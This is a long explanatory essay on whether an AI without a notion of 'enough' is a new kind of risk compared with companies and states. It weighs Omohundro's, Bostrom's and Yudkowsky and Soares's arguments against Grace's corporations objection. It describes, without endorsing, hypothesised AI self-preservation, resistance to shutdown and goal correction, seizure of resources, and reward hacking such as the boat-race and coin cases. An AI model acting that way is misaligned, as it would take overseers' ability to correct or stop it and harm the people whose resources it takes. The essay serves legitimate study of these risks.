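# Whether AI without a notion of "enough" is a different kind of risk from human institutions

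## Optimisation, satiation and the goals that almost any goal requires

Some writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an advanced AI system would pursue its goals without ever having enough, and that this makes it a different kind of danger from any company or state. A person stops eating when full, and a firm often settles for a decent profit. On this argument, a system with no such stopping point would have reason to keep gathering money, machines and influence for as long as more of them helped even slightly. People would sooner or later be in its way. Some critics reply that companies and states already behave like that, and others that nothing forces an AI system to. "Catastrophic" here means globally devastating harm or threats to humanity's existence, autonomy or potential, as in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the debate by Bales,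 D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024).

The example of an agent that makes paperclips helps to define the terms. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, credits him with the original thought experiment. An agent is any system that chooses actions for their results. It need not be conscious or have humanlike desires, as Bales and colleagues point out. Saying that it "values" paperclips means only that it ranks outcomes by the paperclips in them and acts on that ranking.

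### After the tenth paperclip

Economists represent such a ranking with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent is rarely sure what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips, an even chance of twenty or none has an expected utility of ten.

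A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. If its utility function is U(n) = n, where n is the number of paperclips, each additional paperclip is worth as much as the first. The agent therefore keeps making paperclips however many it already has, and looks for more wire to make them from.

If the function has a ceiling, so that U(n) = n up to ten paperclips and stays at 10 after that, the agent has bounded utility, meaning that no outcome can exceed a fixed maximum value. The agent also reaches satiation at ten paperclips. Satiation is the point at which more of a thing adds nothing, or almost nothing, to how much an agent values its situation. The agent's preferences are satiable because a finite amount of resources can fully meet them. Preferences are insatiable if more resources always serve them better.

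An agent with a bounded utility function may never reach the bound. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the safety of agents that settle for good enough, one commenter offers the function n/(n+1), where n is the number of paperclips. Ten paperclips score about 0.909, eleven about 0.917 and a million just under 1. Each extra paperclip still increases the utility, but by a smaller amount than the one before.

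Even the agent whose utility is flat above ten paperclips may keep going, because it cannot be certain that it has ten. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that one of them is defective, leaving nine. Its expected utility is then 9.99, and it could bring that closer to 10 by recounting or making a spare. So once it has ten paperclips, a maximiser with this function works to become more certain of that. Armstrong describes it as obsessively counting the ones it already has.

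A satisficer, in the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts any option that meets a set threshold. In Armstrong's example, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips, and its threshold is an expected utility of nine. Once it is 90% sure it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility reaches nine (0.9 × 10), so it doesn't recount them or build more.

However, the definition determines only which options are acceptable, not which one the agent takes. A plan to make ten paperclips and switch off meets the threshold, and so does a plan to turn a continent into paperclips. Several people in the discussion under Armstrong's post noticed this, and one concluded that a satisficer needs a tie-breaking rule before anyone can predict what it will do. People also use "satisficer" both for an agent that checks whether the expected number of paperclips reaches nine and for one that caps every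 outcome at nine before taking the average. These agents can behave very differently. If a gamble has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, the first agent will accept it because the expected number is ten, while the second will find it almost worthless.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score higher on some measure, whether in training a system or in the system's own planning. It is separate from how much of something an agent wants. An agent that compares a billion plans applies more optimisation pressure than one that compares three, even if all billion plans are for making exactly ten paperclips.

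Training usually optimises for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a test score or quarterly profit. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions so that it takes them more often. If developers reward the paperclip agent according to a counter on the machine, the agent may learn to push the count up without making paperclips. Scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. Bales and colleagues cite a real case in which a system that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race.

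### Three things "enough" can mean

A person who has eaten a large dinner, a worker who has met the day's quota and a firm under a court order have all stopped, but different things would make each of them start again.

A diner who has eaten enough will refuse a free second dinner because they no longer want food, at least until tomorrow. A worker who stops for the day may still want more money or more finished work, but follows a rule about when to stop, and would work longer under a different rule. A firm stopped by a court order still wants exactly what it wanted before the ruling. It will resume immediately if a higher court lifts the order, and until then it has every reason to pay lawyers to challenge it.

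For a paperclip maker, the three are a utility function that stops rising at ten paperclips, an instruction to halt at ten, and an engineer ready to switch the machine off. Which one is in place matters most when the agent is clever enough to tamper with its own restraints. Another commenter under Armstrong's post compares an agent that values paperclips without limit, but has an added stopping rule, to a man who wants as much money as possible and lives under the rule of law, but can exempt himself from it at will. On that view, a rule outside the agent's values will not last unless the agent has some reason of its own to keep it. The comparison is a little unfair to rules, since plenty of workers stop at five without trying to get around the rule.

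Human societies rely heavily on outside force to restrain people. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) observes that laws and enforcement usually keep even sociopaths from doing harm, and he proposes a similar legal structure for autonomous machines.

Institutions, meaning organised bodies of people that outlast their members (here mainly companies and states), can stop in any of these ways. Whether they do depends largely on their aspiration level, the result that a person or organisation treats as good enough. This level may shift with experience, and if it rises after every success, reaching it won't stop an institution for long. For example, a sales team that easily beats its target in March may face a higher one in April.

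### From any goal to survival and resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a chess-playing robot, but he holds that the content of the goal hardly matters, so making paperclips would work equally well as an example. The steps below follow the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

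1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to do most for its goal.
2. Some of those actions change the agent itself. A better planning routine helps with every later paperclip, so the agent has reason to improve itself.
3. A changed agent might pursue something else. One that came to value staples would make few paperclips, so the agent has reason to spell out its goal as a utility function and to protect that function from alteration.
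4. An agent that someone has switched off makes no paperclips, so it has reason to prevent the switching off.
5. Paperclips take matter, energy, space and time. More of these allow more paperclips, so the agent has reason to acquire them, whoever holds them now.

Omohundro calls the results "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The argument depends on the third step more than it seems to. Omohundro supports this step with a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximised some expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He argues that a self-improving system would find such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure that this follows in general, because an agent loses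 little by keeping its inconsistencies if it expects to meet no one clever enough to exploit them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's paper, lists the move to a utility function among the paper's key assumptions. It also notes that some people show no wish for self-improvement in Omohundro's sense, and that many reject high-powered careers.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because achieving them would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He dislikes the word "drive" because an agent can have good instrumental reasons to do something without having a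 drive to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return. Much of what he lists is power-seeking, which means acting to keep or widen one's ability to bring about many different outcomes. He pairs the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so becoming more intelligent would not by itself make the agent lose interest in paperclips.

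The fifth step depends on the assumption that the goal is never finished. Omohundro writes that better outcomes "can usually be achieved as more resources become available". That is always true for the agent with U(n) = n, but it stops being true for the agent whose utility goes flat at ten once it is sure of its ten. The assumption is easy to miss in the chess robot example because Omohundro gives the robot the goal of winning as many games as possible, which nobody can complete. The fourth step depends on a similar but weaker assumption. Bostrom derives self-preservation from a final goal that extends some way into the future, so an agent with nothing left to do would have no such reason to preserve itself.

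Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal nearly always has something left to do. In a footnote, he imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he makes the same point about a target of a million. He reasons that a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it expects to do better by continuing than by stopping, unless it has a special kind of motivation or its goal penalises sweeping effects on the world.

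Designers might ask for only a 95% chance of success. In an essay on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the AI would pick a humanly sensible way of reaching 95%. Danaher says he does not know what to make of all this.

The argument about endless checking depends heavily on checks having no downside. In the earlier example, the agent has ten paperclips and a 1% doubt about one of them. If each round of testing catches and repairs nine-tenths of the remaining error, the first round adds 0.009 to expected utility, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, but their total cannot exceed 0.01. If each round also lowers expected utility by even 0.0005, say because testing might bend a good paperclip, the agent runs two rounds and stops. Bostrom grants this, since his 32-paperclip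 agent continues only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility.

However, the agent counts only its own losses, and its utility function leaves out those of the people whose steel it takes. Bostrom also expects the resources an agent needs for expansion to fall steeply as technology matures, since launching a single self-copying space probe could in time bring in the resources of many star systems. Expansion could then be worthwhile even at steeply declining returns. He adds that it may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology, or for those that compete with others of similar power. Both conditions apply to companies and states.

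Instrumental convergence gives an AI system a reason to seek power but doesn't show that it would succeed. Bales and colleagues discuss separately why an AI system might seek power, why it might get it, why that could end in catastrophe and why anyone would build such a system. They also report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which may be nothing like a typical goal drawn from all possible ones. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes the appeal to instrumental convergence itself, including attempts to prove it mathematically.

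### Two readings of "qualitatively different"

People who call the danger from AI qualitatively different from the danger of companies and states may mean that the mechanism differs, because AI would lack whatever leads people and organisations to stop at some point. Or they may mean that the outcome differs, because the harm could not be undone. People have rebuilt after ruinous companies and murderous governments, but they could not rebuild after their own extinction. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, lists "We don't get a second try" first among the features of what he calls malignant failures, the ones that end in human extinction.

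Whether an agent has a notion of "enough" doesn't settle whether the harm it causes can be reversed. A firm may seek profit without limit, yet a regulator may still break it up and compensate its victims. An AI agent with the goal of making only ten paperclips could do irreversible harm if its surest plan involved disabling everyone able to interfere. Evidence about whether AI systems stop at "enough" therefore bears directly on the mechanism of the risk, but whether the harm can be reversed depends much more on how much power a system could gain and whether anyone could take it back.

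Four positions have formed around these questions:

- An advanced AI system would never be satisfied, and this makes it a new kind of danger, a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend.
- Institutions already pursue profit and power without limit and have not destroyed us, which is the basis of Katja Grace's corporations objection: the standard case for AI catastrophe, applied to companies, would wrongly predict that they destroy us.
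- Advanced AI need not be insatiable, because great intelligence is compatible with wants that a finite amount of resources can meet.
- The danger lies in institutions that no longer need people, once AI does the work for which companies and states have so far depended on them.

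## The case that AI which is never satisfied is a new kind of danger

The case for calling an insatiable AI a new kind of danger has four premises:

1. People and institutions have an "enough", a point past which they stop trying to get more.
2. An advanced AI system would have no such point.
3. An agent with no such point has reason to take everything it can reach, including what people need to live.
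4. An agent much more capable than people would succeed in taking it.

If all four premises are true, advanced AI would combine a motive and an ability that no company or state has combined. But only the first premise implies that the motive is new. Someone who thinks people are as insatiable as an AI would be can reject that premise, accept the other three and still expect a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come close to arguing that AI which is never satisfied is a new kind of danger. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at virtually all mental work) with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. They discuss satiation at length in the book's online answers, where they treat human wants, taken together, as insatiable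 too.

### Whether people have an "enough"

*Can the AI be satisfied* gives oxygen as an example of a satiable want. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody with plenty of air keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. It is harder to get enough wealth, pleasant experiences or admiration. Most people who saw an easy way to become vastly richer would probably take it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that most would also take an easy way to improve the world, and would keep doing so for a long time.

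*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* asks people who say they have no large ambitions whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria if they had a friendly genie. The genie reliably grants what the wisher actually wants and lists the side effects in order of how much the wisher would mind them. If they would consider it, their apparent contentment reflects how much effort large changes take, and is weak evidence of what they would want if the effort were small.

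Bostrom argues that people usually seek far more than their biological needs require, partly for comfort but largely for status, mates, friends and influence. He thinks it is entirely unwarranted to assume that a superintelligence without these social motives would settle for enough computing power to run its own mind, plus perhaps some virtual reality. The value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them. A tonne of uranium ore, for example, was worth nothing to a medieval king. With mature technology, a superintelligence could use almost any matter or energy to run faster or longer, store backup copies of itself or protect itself from attack.

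On either account, the first premise is weaker than it looks. People stop, but often because getting more takes too much effort or money, or because they have no further use for it. Both conditions could change for people too if they had the technology that Bostrom imagines.

### Three ways never to have enough

Yudkowsky and Soares devote most of their argument to the second premise. They argue that a satiable preference plus an insatiable one makes an insatiable set of preferences. Suppose an AI has three wants, and its utility is min(a, 10) + min(b, 10) + 0.001c, where a, b and c are the units of resources it uses on each. The first two wants are satisfied at ten units each. The third is never satisfied, but each unit used on it adds only a thousandth as much utility. Given a million units, the AI puts 20 into the first two wants and the other 999,980 into the third. The low weight means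 the AI serves the third want last, but doesn't limit how many units it uses on it.

According to this argument, an AI that could mostly satisfy its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant would still have a use for everything else in the universe if even one of its wants could never be fully satisfied. How little the AI cared about that want would start to matter if taking more resources were risky or used up much of what it already had, since it would then have something to lose.

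The same result can come about in two other ways. An AI may keep checking its work because it is never certain it has finished, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Or it may want to protect something until the end of time, in which case it could use any amount of matter to build defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. The job takes an afternoon, but the AI could then keep spending energy on making sure the car was red and on building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

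However, they don't expect an AI to have one simple goal. Developers train current systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to make it perform slightly better. Nobody writes the model's goals into it directly. *IABIED Book Review* recounts the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but we enjoy sucralose, which has no calories, and use contraception. The review adds a case from 2022, in which researchers trained an AI on a video game that always had a coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it.

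Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if training produces many unplanned wants, at least one of them will probably be impossible to satisfy. For example, with fifty independent wants, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But wants that come out of the same training process may well not be independent. If something in that process made wants satiable, it could do so for all fifty.

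They also admit that the argument about adding preferences is a simplification. Their underlying reason for the second premise is a claim about how planning works. *Can we just make it lazy?* says that a mind which pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one which pushes a little, stops, and avoids building anything that would push harder. They therefore expect any restraint trained into a system to disappear as it becomes more capable: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." They present this as the recurring lesson of research on the problem so far. It is a judgement about minds that nobody has built yet, and a reader who doesn't share it has much less reason to accept the second premise.

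### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom had described endless checking and endless defence more than ten years earlier. He calls the result "infrastructure profusion", which *Superintelligence 12* defines as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure, at our expense, in pursuit of some goal. He distinguishes it from perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the wording of a request in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. For instance, an AI told to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles.

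In a case of infrastructure profusion, the AI may deliver exactly what its designers wanted. Bostrom's agent that makes 32 paperclips can make them well, but it does damage by building inspection equipment, computers and power stations to become surer of the count. In another of his examples, an AI sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics, and turns everything within reach into computers to work on it. A proof is a clearly finite goal, and the AI can do this damage without misunderstanding the question.

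Limiting the goal to one place doesn't help much either. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, because it could use them to calculate better ways of arranging things at home and to build stronger defences around its territory.

Bostrom argues that impatience need not stop an agent from acquiring more resources. An impatient agent places little value on resources that arrive in the distant future, but it places equally little value on the resources it will use at that time to get them. Suppose that an agent values anything a century away at a hundredth of its present value. If a probe launched at that time would use one unit of resources and promptly bring in three, the agent now values the unit used at 0.01 and the three gained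 at 0.03, so the launch is still worth planning.

*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker points out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. His paperclip agent has no urge to dominate anyone and seeks resources only because they would slightly reduce its doubt. Pinker's objection therefore works against people who infer ambition from intelligence alone, but not against Bostrom's example.

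### Why people would be in the way

An AI that can always use more resources doesn't necessarily have a reason to harm people. The universe is very large, and the AI could in principle leave the Earth alone and take the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and try to protect them. Hardly anyone wants to exterminate them, but to get land and wood, people destroy the forests where chimpanzees live. Already having plenty of land doesn't stop people, because they can keep it and take more. An AI could likewise take both the Earth and the stars. To spare us, it would have to give up a little of what it could take, and it would need a reason to do that.

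Soares describes the same mechanism on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." In *Resources for Chapter 5*, he and Yudkowsky say two claims recur in their replies to more hopeful views. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have little use for us as workers or trading partners. The second is that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

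The chimpanzee comparison depends heavily on the second of these claims. Chimpanzees still exist, and people have given up some land to protect them. An AI with the resources of a galaxy might leave us one planet even if it cared about us only slightly. The comparison therefore implies extinction only if the AI cares less about us than we do about chimpanzees.

The story also fits badly with the first premise. The humans who overrun the forest have satiable appetites, companies and laws. If people have done this to chimpanzees, then a sense of "enough" in most individuals, most of the time, did not prevent it.

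### If an AI could have enough

Yudkowsky and Soares do not stake everything on insatiability. They argue that even an AI whose wants could all be met would probably be deadly, for several reasons:

- Its "enough" might be enormous. An AI that would be content with one solar system or one galaxy might want ours, and might regard us as competitors for it.
- It might see people as a threat even if they had no interest in competing, particularly because people who built one superintelligence could build another that did want the same resources.
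- It would begin on Earth. Even if it needed only a few solar systems' worth of material, the most direct way to get it would start with extracting what is here and making the planet uninhabitable. It could reach its goals without killing us, but might not bother.
- If it did want to keep people around, it might not keep them in conditions that they would choose.

These reasons depend on different facts. An AI that needed only the output of one power plant would have no motive to mine the Earth, so the points about large appetites would not apply. But it might still fear that people would switch off the plant. Its motive to remove that threat would depend on how vulnerable it was and whether doing so would be easier than living with the threat. Limited wants would reduce some of these dangers, but not necessarily all.

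If the fallback argument is right, satiation matters much less than the four premises suggest. An AI with modest goals, no regard for people and the ability to overpower them could still be dangerous if it saw them as a threat. Someone could then accept that advanced AI would have a notion of "enough" and still share most of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears.

### How pressure magnifies a small mistake

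Developers try to give an AI goals close to their own, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically why close might not be good enough.

In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality.

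Suppose that it starts with high diversity and well-being, and gradually shifts attention to the two attributes that it can score:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | What designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

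The system's score rises at every stage. At first the designers gain as well, because revenue and engagement were low and a little attention improves them a lot. After the second row, each further improvement does more harm than good. Between the last two rows, the system raises its score by only 0.14 and eliminates all remaining diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this more generally. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its lowest possible value. If well-being were any higher, the robot could score better by reducing it slightly and using the freed attention to increase revenue, so it would not have settled.

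They also give the exact condition under which any incomplete objective can make the person worse off without limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. In the table nothing falls below zero, so the designers lose only 1.86 compared with where they started.

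The losses can become much larger in a second case. Suppose a person values a + c, the robot values only a, and the limit is eᵃ + eᶜ ≤ 2. Both a and c start at zero. If the robot lowers c to −5, a can rise to about 0.690. If it lowers c to −10, a can rise to about 0.693. By lowering c from −5 to −10, the robot gains about 0.003 and the person loses almost 5. The robot can keep making trades like this until c reaches its minimum.

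If the recommendation system had treated a score of 10 as enough, it would have stopped at the best row in the table. The proof assumes that more of any attribute in the objective always raises the robot's score, and that the robot eventually gets as high a score as it can. So the result shows what an insatiable agent does with an incomplete goal, but it is no reason to think that an AI would be insatiable. A stopping point also wouldn't help much if it were in the wrong place. The designers can't measure well-being, so they would have no easy way of knowing to choose 10 rather than 14.

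Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions. The robot could leave unchanged any attributes that the objective doesn't mention, though they concede that this is difficult when there are many of them and they are unknown. Or the person could keep revising the objective, which works in their model if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or prevent the revisions. An agent with the survival and goal-protection motives that Omohundro and Bostrom describe would have a reason to prevent them.

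The paper's mathematics is not specific to machines. It borrows from the economics of incomplete contracts, in which an employer can never write down everything an employee should do. The result supports the claim that AI is a new kind of danger only if an AI would pursue its incomplete goal further than an employee or a firm does.

### A second gap, and an assumption about errors

The robot in that model has exactly the objective its designer gave it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a real system wouldn't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

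The argument starts from the premise that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective. The model may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. These errors would remain even if the developers had written a perfect objective. So there are two gaps, one between what developers want and what they specify, and another between what they specify and what the trained system does.

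The effect of strong optimisation then depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose developers choose among candidate models by a score that equals true quality plus an error. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The error is usually less than 1, but for one candidate in a thousand it is between 50 and 1,000. If the developers compare ten candidates, probably none will have a huge error, and the winner's quality will be around 9. If they compare 10,000, about ten will have huge errors, and the one with the largest error will usually win. Its quality will be close to 5 on average, little better than a random pick. If models with huge errors also tend to be bad ones, perhaps because they score well by cheating, searching harder gives a worse result than picking at random.

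Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and co-authors on when further optimisation is useful, useless or harmful. It remains useful when extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Proofs exist only for particular families of distributions.

Nobody can check which case applies to a general-purpose AI, because that would require a mathematical description of what people really want. Maier and colleagues nevertheless regard the harmful case as a plausible default, because human preferences have many dimensions and the error can grow along any of them that the objective leaves unconstrained. The worry is reasonable, but they have no measurements to support it. To get from a harmful error to a loss of human control, they rely on instrumental convergence.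 They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

The gap between the training objective and the trained system is also a reason to doubt that AI will never be satisfied. If training reliably fails to produce a system that maximises its objective, it may fail to produce a maximiser of anything. A system full of errors could pursue a strange goal relentlessly or pursue no single goal with much persistence, and the errors alone don't make the first more likely.

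### Whether it would succeed

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) base their argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* on the point that a flawed goal does little harm if the agent pursuing it can't achieve much. They study objectives that score outcomes, such as rewarding an agent for curing cancer without specifying how. Such objectives let an AI find methods that nobody has thought of, which makes them both attractive and dangerous.

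Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies on the floor. The second is superintelligent and understands the world thoroughly, but pursues an objective chosen at random. It does everything in its power to bring about outcomes that score highly on that objective, and these may look nothing like the world as we know it. Marklund and colleagues define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the first robot's useless performance and the second's disastrous one.

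They then prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective of this type leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. The same objective can produce valuable results when the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. On this view, a company may survive choosing a bad target partly because its ability to reach that target is limited.

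The result makes ability central to the danger, but it doesn't establish the fourth premise. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that knows its environment, including any people who might resist, and chooses the best possible policy in it. A real system would start out much weaker and would have to reach that position while others could still interfere.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that AI could overpower humanity is the history of our own species. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they cite this as proof that general intelligence can transform the world, since people had more of it than other animals and remade the planet as a result. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled. Human history shows that a large advantage in intelligence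 can be decisive, but not how large an AI's advantage would be. Humans also have a chance to inspect AI, restrict it or build rivals to it before it gains such an advantage, which chimpanzees never had with us.

The answer also affects the third premise. Whether an insatiable agent has reason to take something depends on what it would lose by taking it. If people could defeat it, or could offer it more through trade than it would gain by force, it might do best by cooperating. Bostrom accepts that circumstances could make promoting human welfare the best route to almost any goal, but he warns against relying on this. An agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goals would stop as soon as it expected to do better without us.

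## The case that human institutions already optimise without limit

Many companies keep trying to grow however large they already are. They outlive their founders and can do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. States have sought territory, arms and influence in much the same way. If these institutions have no sense of "enough", then people have lived among such agents for centuries. They have done great harm, but humanity has survived. So either wanting without limit is less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or the danger of AI depends on something else.

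### Grace's argument, premise by premise

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, takes the usual argument for AI catastrophe and rewrites it about companies. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, first reduces that argument to three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). With "corporation" in place of "AI system", they run roughly as follows:

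1. Any given company is likely to pursue goals. Pursuing goals pays, and a company that pursues them inconsistently has some reason to become more consistent.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify what people want, and most other goals give a company reason to control everything. A goal such as maximising revenue may be useful for a while, until the company has enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society. Even if somebody found an acceptable goal, there is no known procedure for giving it to a company.
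3. Companies with bad goals could take control of the future from people. They might do it quickly, through extraordinary technology or strategy, or slowly, as their greater intelligence brought them more and more of the world's power and resources.

The argument concludes that the future will very likely be bad. Grace grants that a couple of parts of it don't carry over from AI to companies, but she doesn't think the argument needs them. The obvious ones are the passages about machine learning, since companies aren't trained by gradient descent. Companies have a rough equivalent, because staff learn to hit their targets in ways that managers never intended.

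Grace thinks the rewritten argument points to real problems with companies, but people don't generally think those problems threaten human existence. If the same reasoning gives a false answer about companies, it must be wrong or incomplete when applied to AI.

Grace considers several possible reasons why companies haven't destroyed the world. They consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She accepts that any of these could be the explanation, but says the argument about AI then has to include it. For example, someone who says companies are safe because they consist of people must add a premise that AI systems would lack this restraint, and must show that the restraint is what has kept people safe.

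People who argue that AI is dangerous usually describe the danger rather loosely, as an agent that is more capable than a person and wants something different from what people want. Large companies already fit that description, so anyone making the argument has to specify how much more capable the agent must be, and in what respects.

Grace makes a similar point about the difficulty of taking over. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help, but it is so difficult and takes so many resources that nobody looking for romance should consider it. For the same reason, a company could want profit without limit and still never find a coup worth attempting. AI systems might be able to overpower people much more easily, but Grace asks whether it would be easy enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one available.

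Her second premise is also weaker than it may look. She describes companies' goals as clearly out of line with human goals, but with enough overlap that many people are broadly glad companies exist. A supermarket aims for high margins, but it still has to sell food people want to eat. If partial overlap has been good enough in companies, it might be in AI systems too. But the overlap might depend on companies needing customers, in which case an AI system that needed nothing from anyone could be much worse.

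Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Companies as "slow AI"

Several writers compared companies with AI before Grace did, and most drew a different lesson. In his talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls companies "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their development to no later than 1844, when a British law let people register a company for a fee. He notes that Elon Musk, who worries about an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips, runs companies that maximise batteries, solar panels and cargo sent into orbit.

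Stross applies instrumental convergence to these companies, saying that making money is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals. Whether a firm makes beer or sells life insurance, it must bring in revenue or go bankrupt or be taken over by a bigger one.

Stross's comparison with breathing weakens his case, because people can have enough air. Similarly, a firm that needs revenue to survive needs only enough to cover its costs, which is a finite amount. To show that firms never have enough, Stross also needs his claims that rivals eliminate firms that fall behind, so the amount needed keeps rising, and that owners design companies to maximise the return on their investment.

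Stross's main example of the resulting harm is the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. He cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year. But regulation has made cars far safer. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s.

He thinks regulation fails in two main ways. Industries may capture the bodies meant to control them, partly because the people who understand a complex industry tend to have worked in it. Regulators may also be too slow. Uber had already spread around the world when the European Court of Justice ruled, about eight years after the company's founding, that it was a taxi service.

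Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, addresses the idea of "enough" more directly in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He discusses Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could be brilliant but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies already behave this way. The people who run them are capable of such reflection, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He believes that fears of superintelligent AI are sincere but reflect "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue."

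The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that companies and future AI systems would be powerful optimisers that don't share the full range of human values. But he doesn't see how this resemblance could show that fears about AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, but nobody concludes that people will never build one. He also points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory of AI risk before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

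Alexander is right that explaining why billionaires believe something doesn't show that it is false. He also has a good answer to Chiang's puzzle about the brilliant AI that never reflects. He says Facebook in some sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it is made up of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. An AI could likewise understand that people dislike its strawberry fields but have no reason to care.

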